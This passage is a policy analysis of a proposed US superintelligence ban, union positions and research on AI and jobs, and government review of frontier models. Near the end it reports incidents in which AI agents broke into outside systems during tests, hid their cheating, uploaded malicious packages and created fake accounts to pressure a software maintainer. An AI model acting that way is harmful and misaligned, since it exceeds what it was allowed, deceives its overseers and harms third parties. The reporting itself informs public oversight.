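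The first definition sets a much lower bar than the usual one, on which superintelligence far exceeds the best humans at nearly everything. A system that only matches people across many tasks is closer to what the industry calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might already qualify as AGI. If he is right, the bill could ban a product that was already on sale. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the threshold in the bill's text as beating human performance in most domains or tasks, which would allow more systems. Under either definition, a court or regulator would have to decide which humans to compare a model with, since outperforming the average adult is much easier than outperforming specialists in every field.

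The second definition avoids that problem, but nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government by letting it try, so officials would have to judge from smaller signs. The bill lists some of these as "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Casar presented the bill as a ban on any system with such traits, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. Under Casar's reading, the bill would probably ban some existing systems, because OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the Hugging Face attack.

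The bill would impose an immediate, temporary pause on work on "advanced" AI, defined as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. Sanders used the same figure in his ownership bill. Casar stressed that work on other AI could continue, and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs.

The pause would end when a new federal department was fully staffed and had written clear rules, so its length would depend on whoever was in charge of the hiring. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and one who liked it could quickly fill them with people who would write lenient rules.

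The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence with a seat in the cabinet and an expert advisory board. A company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release. The department would monitor models throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as evading shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

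**Penalties.** People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

The new department would work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere. The United States would also use its allies and export controls to stop other countries from building it.

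The bill did not yet have a number when Sanders and Casar unveiled it. Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind.

Some members of the wider alliance think the bill goes too far. The Alliance for Secure AI signed the declaration in March, but its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, would not endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach". These positions are compatible because the declaration's prohibition would end once the public wanted superintelligence and scientists agreed it was safe, while the bill has no such condition for ending its "permanent" ban. Supporters of superintelligence would need a later Congress to vote to repeal that ban. To end the declaration's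 prohibition, they would need to win a scientific argument, and the declaration does not specify who would judge it.

### Where the allies disagree

The widest split is over China. Sanders wants a treaty and compares it to the nuclear agreement that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", reached with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Bannon told the assembly that the United States should "quarantine every aspect" of AI from the Chinese Communist Party before it turned to regulation at home. He wanted to deny China all chips, including those from the black market, and end its free use of American technology.

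Sanders and Bannon answer Johnson's objection that China will win if America slows down in different ways. Sanders says both countries should slow down together. Bannon says America can regulate its own companies without falling behind once it has crippled the competition. A treaty would fail if either side could cheat undetected. Cutting off China's chip supply wouldn't work if China could make its own chips or smuggle in enough of them.

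In principle, the United States could negotiate with Beijing while cutting off its chips, and Sanders and Casar's bill includes export controls. Cutting off chips might give Beijing a reason to negotiate. It might also convince Beijing that Washington wanted to win the race rather than end it, especially while Trump was telling the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Sanders would use export controls to stop superintelligence everywhere, but Bannon's quarantine would make sense even if America intended to build superintelligence itself.

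The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. Steinhauser, a former Republican strategist, has called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would start the pause immediately, with negotiations to follow, so the United States would be exposed to the risk Johnson describes for as long as the talks lasted.

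Members of the alliance also disagree, less openly, about ownership. Sanders wants the public to own half of the AI companies and also wants to forbid them to build what many of their investors are paying for. These aims are compatible, since a public owner could accept lower profits in return for safety, but the $7 trillion value he estimates for the public's shares would be hard to sustain during a pause of unknown length. The declaration's signatories avoided this problem by not mentioning public ownership, and the Trump supporters who signed the May letter asked for approval of models but not for public shares in the companies.

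The allies also differ over whom they distrust. Sanders and Casar mostly blame the companies and propose a powerful new department. Toscano blames both Silicon Valley and the federal government. The declaration accommodates both views by saying that major changes to work and society need democratic support, "not unilateral corporate or government decree".

Each wing also seems to assume that its own side will hold the presidency. The signatories of the May letter wanted Trump to decide which models Americans could use, but a Democratic successor would inherit that power. Sanders called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing", but Trump would have chosen the first secretary of artificial intelligence if Sanders's bill had passed in 2026. Both wings would have to accept that their opponents will sometimes run whatever they create.

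### Criticism from left and right

The World Socialist Web Site, a Trotskyist publication, made the harshest attack from the left. It accused Sanders and the union leaders of "politically legitimizing the fascist right" by appearing with Bannon and Kremer, and of diverting public anger at Trump into a harmless channel. It also pointed out that speakers who denounced oligarchs were guests of an institute that Musk helped launch with $10 million in 2015 and that received about $665 million in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

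Sanders responds to such complaints by saying that regulating AI is neither a progressive nor a conservative issue. The organisers said they could maintain a space based on trust by focusing on "our common humanity". Neither reply fully addresses what Bannon and Kremer gain from appearing with a popular socialist and the country's biggest union federation, which is probably some respectability. The claim that the event protected Trump is weaker, because Sanders attacked him in his speech and two of the Republicans there had come to press for rules that Trump was resisting.

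Critics on the right worry that left-leaning donors are using Humans First to infiltrate conservative politics. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, set up the project that became Humans First. The Washington Examiner traces early funding to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz belongs to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and often rank AI among the greatest dangers. The Bull Moose Project, a pro-Trump advocacy group, claims that the movement has spent $5.9 billion in six years on causes that are mostly left of centre, and has hired Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover". Jordan Schachtel, a conservative publisher, said that Humans First had merely put a new "wrapper" on a product.

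Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given money to the Center for AI Safety in several years, that Humans First had separated from the center before she arrived, and that "we have not taken any money from him." She added that the people calling her a grifter were grifters themselves, and that many others had taken money from AI companies and would not dare to speak out.

The critics are right about where the group came from. Its main demand, government approval of the most powerful models, also fits their theory fairly well, because it is the sort of rule that people worried about catastrophe ask for. Kremer's complaints about censorship and about chatbots that harm children would lead more naturally to rules on platforms and on products for children. But her campaign against data centres responds mostly to what many conservative voters dislike about AI and has little to do with catastrophic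 risk. Bannon, Beck and the evangelical leaders also had large audiences long before anyone asked them to sign a declaration, so it is hard to believe that donors invented the conservative wing. Donors more plausibly paid for the meetings where it found its allies.

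## What unions want and the dispute over jobs

Several union leaders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, but most union demands concern employers more than AI companies. Unions want a say in how a hospital, school or film studio uses AI, whoever made the software. No major union appears to have endorsed public ownership of AI companies, and the construction unions are helping those companies grow.

### Bargaining rights before shares

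The AFL-CIO brings together 65 unions with nearly 15 million workers. Its main statement on AI, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets out eight principles. The first is that employers should negotiate with workers before introducing new technology. If AI removes jobs, employers should give advance notice, and the affected workers should get income support, retraining and help finding other work. A person would have to review automated decisions, and workers could appeal those about hiring, pay, schedules, discipline and dismissal. Workers in safety-sensitive jobs could overrule an AI system without being punished.

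The AFL-CIO also wants AI developers to get creative workers' consent and pay them before training models on their work. The payments would share some of the wealth from AI, but only with the people whose work the developers used, whereas Sanders's fund would pay every American the same amount. The AFL-CIO's principles don't mention a public dividend or public ownership.

These demands are moderate enough to have some support in both parties. Sen. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, and Rep. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, urged the Trump administration to adopt them, as Kelly's office describes in *Kelly, Fitzpatrick Lead Bipartisan Letter Backing AFL-CIO AI Principles to Protect Workers*.

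On 26 March 2026 the AFL-CIO held a "Workers First AI Summit" in Washington. Two days earlier, executives and Trump officials had praised AI at a rival event that OpenAI and Google helped fund, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Schism Grips Washington as Tech, Labor Vie for Upper Hand* (2026). Corporate representatives spoke at the unions' summit too, according to the federation's account in WNYLaborToday's *This Is How We Build A Future That Works For All* (2026), and Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, told attendees she wanted "unconventional partnerships".

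Three weeks later Shuler sounded much angrier. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) quotes her at a press conference with Sanders, where she called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous". Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* reports that the leaders of the auto workers' union and the two big teachers' unions also attended. But the AFL-CIO's policy changed much less than its tone. North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention* shows that in June delegates again asked for bargaining over new technology, limits on surveillance and protections for workers whom AI might replace.

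Individual unions apply the same ideas to their own industries. SAG-AFTRA went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and its contract with the film studios requires them to get an actor's consent and pay the actor before they use a digital copy. The Communications Workers of America, which represents telephone, call-centre and video game workers, reached a deal with a Microsoft game company in the same year. The company must warn the union when AI might affect its members' work and bargain over it if asked. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) reports that weak federal oversight is pushing more unions to seek such protections in their contracts.

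The Teamsters, whose members include truck and delivery drivers, want a firmer limit on automation. They have campaigned for state laws requiring a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed such bills in 2023 and 2024.

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) is as concerned with pupils as with jobs. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that its president, Randi Weingarten, wants to keep pupils from using AI in elementary schools and to ban companion chatbots for anyone under 16. AFSCME, the main union for state and local government workers, is more worried about budgets. In its August resolution, *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), the union complains that officials who are short of money use AI tools as an excuse to cut services, eliminate jobs and outsource work. The building trades mainly want their members to build the data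 centres.

Sanders's press release for his ownership bill names no union supporters, although he had stood beside union leaders two months earlier. Shuler came closest to giving a union view of public ownership in June, when Mueller asked her about Trump's suggestion that AI companies give shares to the government. She said the AFL-CIO had taken no position on such deals but that ceding equity had not "necessarily been our vision" of a fairer economy. She also doubted Trump would follow through, since his schemes in other industries "seem to never manifest". She was speaking before Sanders introduced his bill, so she was not rejecting it. It is unclear where the Teamsters, the Communications Workers and SAG-AFTRA stand on public ownership.

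Unions are not very interested in shares, which makes sense because a union gets its strength from negotiating with an employer, and a payment of $1,000 a year would not replace anyone's wages. Many labour leaders would rather have the government create jobs. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's labour federation, praised a plan by the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna to hire a million Americans for public works and technical training, calling it "way more developed" than Newsom's order to study AI's effects on workers. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, argues that full employment is better than cash payments because workers with several job offers can demand better pay. Some socialists go further and oppose public ownership itself. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues against it on the grounds that AI exists to cheapen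 labour whoever owns it.

Few workers have a union to bargain for them, which limits what bargaining can achieve. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) cites government figures that about 11% of construction workers belonged to a union in 2025, but only 5.9% of other private-sector workers did. A clause about AI in a union contract therefore doesn't cover most office workers.

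Unions need laws to protect everyone else, and they expect the states to pass them. Shuler told Mueller that state legislatures are "really where the game is". Unions therefore strongly oppose federal preemption of state laws. The AFL-CIO, the AFT and AFSCME argued in a joint letter that a federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling". The letter was published by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions. In June, when members of both parties released their framework to override many state AI laws, Weingarten and Sara Nelson, the president of the flight attendants' union, answered "Hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*.

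### Data centres divide the unions

At his April press conference with the unions, Sanders called for a moratorium on building data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. The moratorium would last until Congress passed rules on AI at work. Bloomberg Law found that only two of the union leaders beside him, from National Nurses United and the flight attendants' union, explicitly favoured slowing down. Only the nurses had formally endorsed his bill. Weingarten later said "We did not call for" the moratorium, though the university professors' association, which belongs to the AFT, endorsed it. Shuler confirmed to Mueller that she wouldn't support a moratorium.

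The nurses complain that hospital executives use AI to justify unsafe staffing levels, override nurses' judgement and watch them at work. A halt to data centre construction would give AI companies a strong reason to want Congress to pass workplace rules, since they could not expand until it did. The halt would not stop these practices directly, because hospitals could keep running their software in existing data centres.

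The building trades would lose work immediately under a moratorium. Data centres account for 2.3% of American construction spending, and more than 4,000 already operate. North America's Building Trades Unions, which represents more than three million workers in the United States and Canada, has partnerships with OpenAI and Microsoft to build facilities and train workers. In May the electrical workers' union urged all of its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban on construction. Todd Vachon, a labour researcher at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law that construction workers depend on their union to find them the next job, and that until they get one they live on unemployment benefits, which can run out.

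The unions also help the companies politically by bringing supporters to city council meetings and talking to local politicians, which is valuable where residents dislike the project. Levy (2026), in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, describes this alliance as pushing back against local opposition and "redrawing political lines". A council member may find it harder to turn away local electricians than a technology executive.

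The AFL-CIO tried to settle the dispute at its June convention in Minneapolis, where delegates voted to demand that companies build data centres with union labour and pay their share of energy and water costs. Shuler had already called the conflict a "false choice". Explaining the compromise from the builders' side, the sheet metal workers' union, SMART (2026), said that many of its members build data centres and that it opposes cheap contractors, tax giveaways and the use of AI to exploit workers.

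That satisfies people who object to how companies build data centres. It does little for a call-centre worker who fears the software that runs in them, because the same software can run whether or not union electricians wired the building. Nelson said the resolution fell short. Vachon pointed out that the AFL-CIO had eventually found a way to handle similar disputes over climate change, but that this time "the actual technology is the threat." *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that some leaders who embrace AI also face resistance from their own members.

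The Democratic Party is divided in the same way, including in Michigan. On 1 June 2026 Governor Gretchen Whitmer appeared with Altman at the building site of a 1.65-million-square-foot data centre. Cappelletti and Kim report that her team promised more than 2,500 union construction jobs. Representative Rashida Tlaib, also a Michigan Democrat, called the project "disgusting" and said she was disappointed in Whitmer. Local activists criticised it too. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from the state, said the opposition was "coming from the ground up".

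Whitmer could point to 2,500 jobs in a known place, which would go mostly to people who know they want them, although construction jobs end when construction does. If the finished data centre helps employers replace workers, those workers could be anywhere in the country, and nobody could trace a particular lost job to a building in Michigan. Whitmer also argued that companies will build data centres anyway, so Michigan may as well host them and hold them to a high standard. That is a reasonable argument for one governor, but if every governor makes it, companies can build wherever standards are lowest.

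Data centres became the first local fight over AI because they are the part of the industry that local people can see and might be able to stop. Michigan residents can't vote on whether OpenAI releases a model, but a data centre needs land, power, water and often a tax break, and councils, utilities and state legislatures have some control over those. A data centre also burdens its neighbours, for example by raising demand for electricity and water, while most of its customers live elsewhere.

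These complaints appeal to people who may not care about automation. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wants no more data centres until the companies agree to pay for their own electricity and water. Ohio and Virginia, which once courted data centres, have moved to reconsider their tax incentives. At a congressional hearing, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, held up jars of brown water from a Georgia county where Meta had built a data centre. Even AFSCME, in *Data Centers* (2026), worries about the pressure on water utilities and the investment they will need.

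Blocking a data centre is an imprecise form of public control because it stops harmless computing along with dangerous computing. The company can also try to build in another county, and blocking the site can't protect anyone from models that already run elsewhere. Hawley's conditions might make data centres more acceptable, because a company that could afford its own power plant would remove its neighbours' best argument against the project.

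### Is AI already costing jobs?

Most research on this question starts by scoring occupations for "exposure", meaning how much of the work AI could do or speed up. Researchers then compare employment in the more and less exposed jobs since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. These comparisons are hard to interpret because interest rates rose sharply around the same time, and companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped hiring. Both changes could hurt office jobs, which are also the jobs most exposed to AI.

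The largest recent estimate comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) explains that the researchers projected the 2005–2019 growth trend in white-collar jobs to the present. On that trend there would be about 33.4 million such jobs, but there are about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or around 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report says the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place" rather than losing jobs.

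This method can show that something has changed but not that AI caused the change. It assumes that white-collar work would otherwise have kept growing at its old pace, so anything that slowed the growth adds to the 1.5 million. The researchers mention interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. A second figure in the report is more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job adverts was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while across the whole economy it had barely changed. That makes AI a more likely cause, though the gap is small and the industries that use AI most may also have recruited unusually many beginners in 2021.

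In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined individual workers' payroll records up to June 2026 from ADP, a payroll processor. They found no general loss of jobs. But employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

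The 19% figure compares these young workers' employment in more exposed occupations with their employment in less exposed ones. It does not mean that a fifth of them lost their jobs. Employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. If both groups start at 100, they end at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. About half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

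Two details of the Stanford study make AI a plausible cause. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and employment is flat or rising where AI mostly assists people. Young workers' losses are also mainly in jobs that depend on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, the kind language models handle best. High interest rates would not obviously produce either pattern, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked.

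But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the differences began before many people used generative AI. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the gap AI caused.

The best-known example in the first version of this research, from August 2025, was young software developers, whose employment had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Software alone is a poor test case because technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. The 2026 revision therefore excludes technology firms and computer occupations, and the gap remains. Evidence from inside companies is mixed. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, cite research linking the adoption of Copilot, a Microsoft AI assistant, to more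 hiring of entry-level software engineers. The assistant may make beginners more useful, or growing companies may just be quicker to buy it.

Government records, which cover far more employers than ADP does, show a similar decline. The Census Bureau's *You're (not) Hired* (2026) compares industries in each state and finds that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Fewer hires caused most of the fall, and hiring dropped almost immediately. That speed casts a little doubt on ChatGPT as the cause, because few employers could have reorganised their work around it within months, although some may have paused hiring because they expected to. The study estimates that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the decline, and it finds some evidence that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

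Researchers can also follow graduates instead of jobs. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) scores each college major's exposure to AI by the occupations its graduates usually entered. An advantage of this method is that students chose their majors before anyone knew how AI would affect them. According to the Census Bureau's summary of the paper, employment among the most exposed new graduates fell by 5 percentage points at first and their earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a shop counts as employed, so job totals alone would understate the harm. But a slump unrelated to AI in the industries that hire these graduates would look much the same.

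Meng and Chen tested how unusual the recent decline is. They compared how far young workers had fallen behind older ones in exposed industries with the same difference in other industries, and found a gap of about 16%. The same calculation for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths, long before generative AI, gave gaps of 15% to 18%. So young workers in these industries can fall this far behind without AI.

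In both of those recessions, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, whereas in the recent episode their employment held steady. The gap is also unusually large for a period without a downturn. But in household survey data, the result depends heavily on the method. One way of combining the figures gives a gap of about 12%, and another gives about 2%, which could easily be chance.

If AI harms workers mostly by reducing hiring, the unions' main demands would do little to prevent that harm. Advance notice of layoffs does not help people who were never hired, and those people do not belong to the union that is bargaining. Meng and Chen note that hiring less can protect existing staff at the expense of outsiders. An employer could therefore promise a union no AI layoffs, keep the promise, and still cut jobs by not replacing people who leave. To help young workers, a union would have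 to bargain over how many people the company hires, or support public job programmes like Khanna's.

### Studies that find little effect

The strongest evidence against large job losses comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers about their use of AI chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. This let them compare people and workplaces that had adopted AI with those that had not, instead of guessing from job titles. Most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots, and workers said they were more productive. Yet Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out any effect on earnings or hours larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. Employers had changed people's tasks, for instance by having them check AI's work.

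Those two years ended in late 2024, when AI systems could do far less office work on their own than they can now. Danish employers may also respond differently from American ones. The study is good evidence that chatbots had not caused large losses in Denmark by then, but it provides little evidence about the agents employers use in 2026.

American research that measures adoption at individual firms has produced different results from the Danish study. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises one such study, which found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at companies that adopted AI, mainly because they hired junior staff more slowly. However, companies that were already planning to hire fewer junior staff might have been more likely to adopt AI.

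In Norway, researchers found that young people in occupations exposed to AI were doing slightly worse, but the differences were too small to be statistically significant. They told NTNU (2026), the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, that it was "simply too early to tell" what would happen next. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) concludes that AI exposure does not appear to be driving the weak job market for young graduates, although the institute's ties to the unions might make it seem likely to blame AI. It notes that as late as 2017, young graduates were more likely to work in jobs that did not need a degree than they are today.

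AI might also reduce pay without reducing employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, used records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude to measure exposure in 321 occupations. It found no effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations after 2023, with the lowest earners hit hardest. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found most of the change in employment and little in base pay. The results are not fully comparable because Edlich and Slok combine all ages, so their average could hide a fall in hiring of people in their early twenties.

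The evidence suggests that AI has probably made it harder for some young Americans to get their first office job. It does not support the claim that AI has put large numbers of experienced people out of work. It also makes it hard to blame AI alone for the 1.5 million missing jobs in the Burning Glass figure. If experienced workers have mostly kept pace, AI can't account for all of those jobs unless nearly all of them would have gone to people starting their careers.

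### What executives predicted

AI executives made some of the most alarming forecasts about jobs, several of which Mills Rodrigo (2026) collects in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* In 2019 Altman predicted that "entire classes of jobs" would disappear for good if AI took off, and in 2023 he said jobs would definitely go away, "full stop". Musk said in 2024 that in a benign scenario probably nobody would have a job. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and raise unemployment to as much as 20%.

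Altman tempered his predictions in May 2026, and in the week of his visit to Michigan he said that the effect on jobs had been "less than many people in our field expected". That agrees with most of the research, at least for the workforce as a whole. But he was describing the past few years, and he could still expect mass job losses later. He also had good reason to sound reassuring, because he was promoting a disputed data centre and meeting politicians from both parties that week.

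Anthropic has not retreated in the same way. In September it published three scenarios for the American job market, and Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, reports that the United States could lose a fifth of its white-collar jobs in four years. That is a smaller share than the half in Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs, but it includes experienced workers, so it could mean just as many losses. A loss of that size would be more than four times the shortfall that Burning Glass measured.

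These predictions can affect jobs before they come true. Mills Rodrigo points out that employers already use AI to justify cutting labour costs, whether or not it can do the work. AFSCME makes the same complaint about state and local governments. A union with the right to bargain over such cuts could at least demand evidence that AI can do the work.

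## National security as a reason for government control

Security officials worry more about who can use the most capable models, and for what, than about AI's effect on jobs. They want a say in who receives models that could help an attacker, which would lead companies to release less. Military leaders also object when a company restricts how they use a model they have paid for, and they want it to allow more uses. In 2026 the Trump administration made both demands of Anthropic.

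### Models as strategic assets

A model that can find flaws in software helps attackers as much as it helps the people who maintain the software. If hospitals, banks and power companies can use it for a month before anyone else, they can repair the flaws it finds. If criminals and foreign intelligence services get it on the same day, they can attack every system that nobody has repaired yet. From this point of view, choosing a release date is a security decision, but the company making that decision is also thinking about customers and rivals, and usually can't see secret intelligence about other governments' plans.

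The argument is even stronger for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a head start helps defenders less. A software company can release a patch overnight, but a new vaccine takes months at best.

Officials also regard frontier models as American assets that China wants. Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, aims in part to protect American "ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries." Bannon's proposed quarantine of China and Sanders's proposed treaty with it would both require a government that can restrict whom American companies sell to or what they build.

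For this, the government needs to see a model early, be able to delay its release, and have some influence over who uses it first, but it doesn't need to own anything.

### Mythos and the break-ins

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a restricted release of Mythos Preview, a model that could autonomously exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications. The company gave it to about 50 organisations to find and repair flaws in their software, and did not put it on sale. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies before giving anyone outside the company access.

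Restricting Mythos was cautious, but it also conceded the officials' main point. If a model is too dangerous to sell to everyone, somebody has to choose who gets it, and Anthropic had made that choice itself. When the company planned to add another 70 organisations, the White House objected on national security grounds. It also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the new users and the government, a concern that had more to do with the government's priority access than with keeping the model from attackers.

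The administration took office promising to leave AI companies alone, but changed its position because of Mythos. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported in early May that the White House was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. A day later, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the earlier policy of rapid innovation without guardrails.

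A series of accidents followed, the best known of which was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

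These accidents helped the case for control because it no longer depended on a hypothetical terrorist or spy. The companies' own products had done the hacking, in tests meant to make them safer. But the accidents cannot explain the June order, since Anthropic disclosed its first ones at the end of July. They also suggest that the order applies too late, because officials who examine a model shortly before release can't prevent an accident in the company's own tests months earlier.

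Government testers can make the same mistakes. In July the UK AI Security Institute ran a test in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. Moving the tests from companies to the state would not make them safe unless the state was better at keeping models away from the internet.

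### The executive order of 2 June

Most of the order concerns computer security in general, and only a short part covers the review of frontier AI. The order directs agencies to strengthen their own defences and creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate finding and repairing software flaws.

The order applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The decision depends on classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify, so the order leaves out biological risk, which is half of the usual security case.

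A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access to it for up to 30 days, under rules to protect the company's secrets. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early. This gives the government some influence over who gets early access, which Anthropic decided alone for Mythos.

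In the order's text, the 30-day period comes before the company gives the model to its trusted partners, though news reports usually describe it as a review before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before everyone else does, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

The order is entirely voluntary on paper. It has no penalty for a company that does not take part and no procedure for refusing a release, and under one clause, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company could not rely on it to sue if officials kept a model for 60 days.

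Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the executive order on 21 May, with technology executives present, but cancelled the event. PBS quotes him as saying that America was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead." He reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

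The main change cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Mitchell describes the abandoned version as broader, but Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, found the two versions substantially the same. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis for the lobbying firm's clients, Cooksey called the signing "a minor win for the tech industry" and pointed out that the government still decides which models count. The officials who wanted a review therefore got one, though Sacks won a shorter wait. Cappelletti and Kim reported that Sanders took the order as a sign that even this administration was "beginning to catch on."

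### How the review has worked since June

Companies joined quickly. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that by 24 June OpenAI, Google and others had submitted their latest models, and the White House was publicly pressing Meta to do the same. Two days later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would release GPT-5.6 first to a limited number of government-vetted organisations.

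The order gave officials 60 days to design the detailed framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that they had met the deadline, but that the White House would not reveal what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. On 10 September, a day after Anthropic disclosed its fourth break-in, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House was still withholding the framework. It remained unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether participating companies could still share models with other governments.

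The administration has also made existing reviews less open. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used to publish reports on the models it examined. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told the center to pause publication while the administration put the order into effect, amid a fight inside the White House over who should review models. The order favours the security agencies by putting the NSA in charge of deciding which models qualify and giving Commerce only a consulting role.

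There are decent reasons to keep the tests secret. A company that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and foreign governments could learn what the NSA considers dangerous. But these reasons don't explain why the public can't be told how long a review has lasted or what happens when officials dislike the results.

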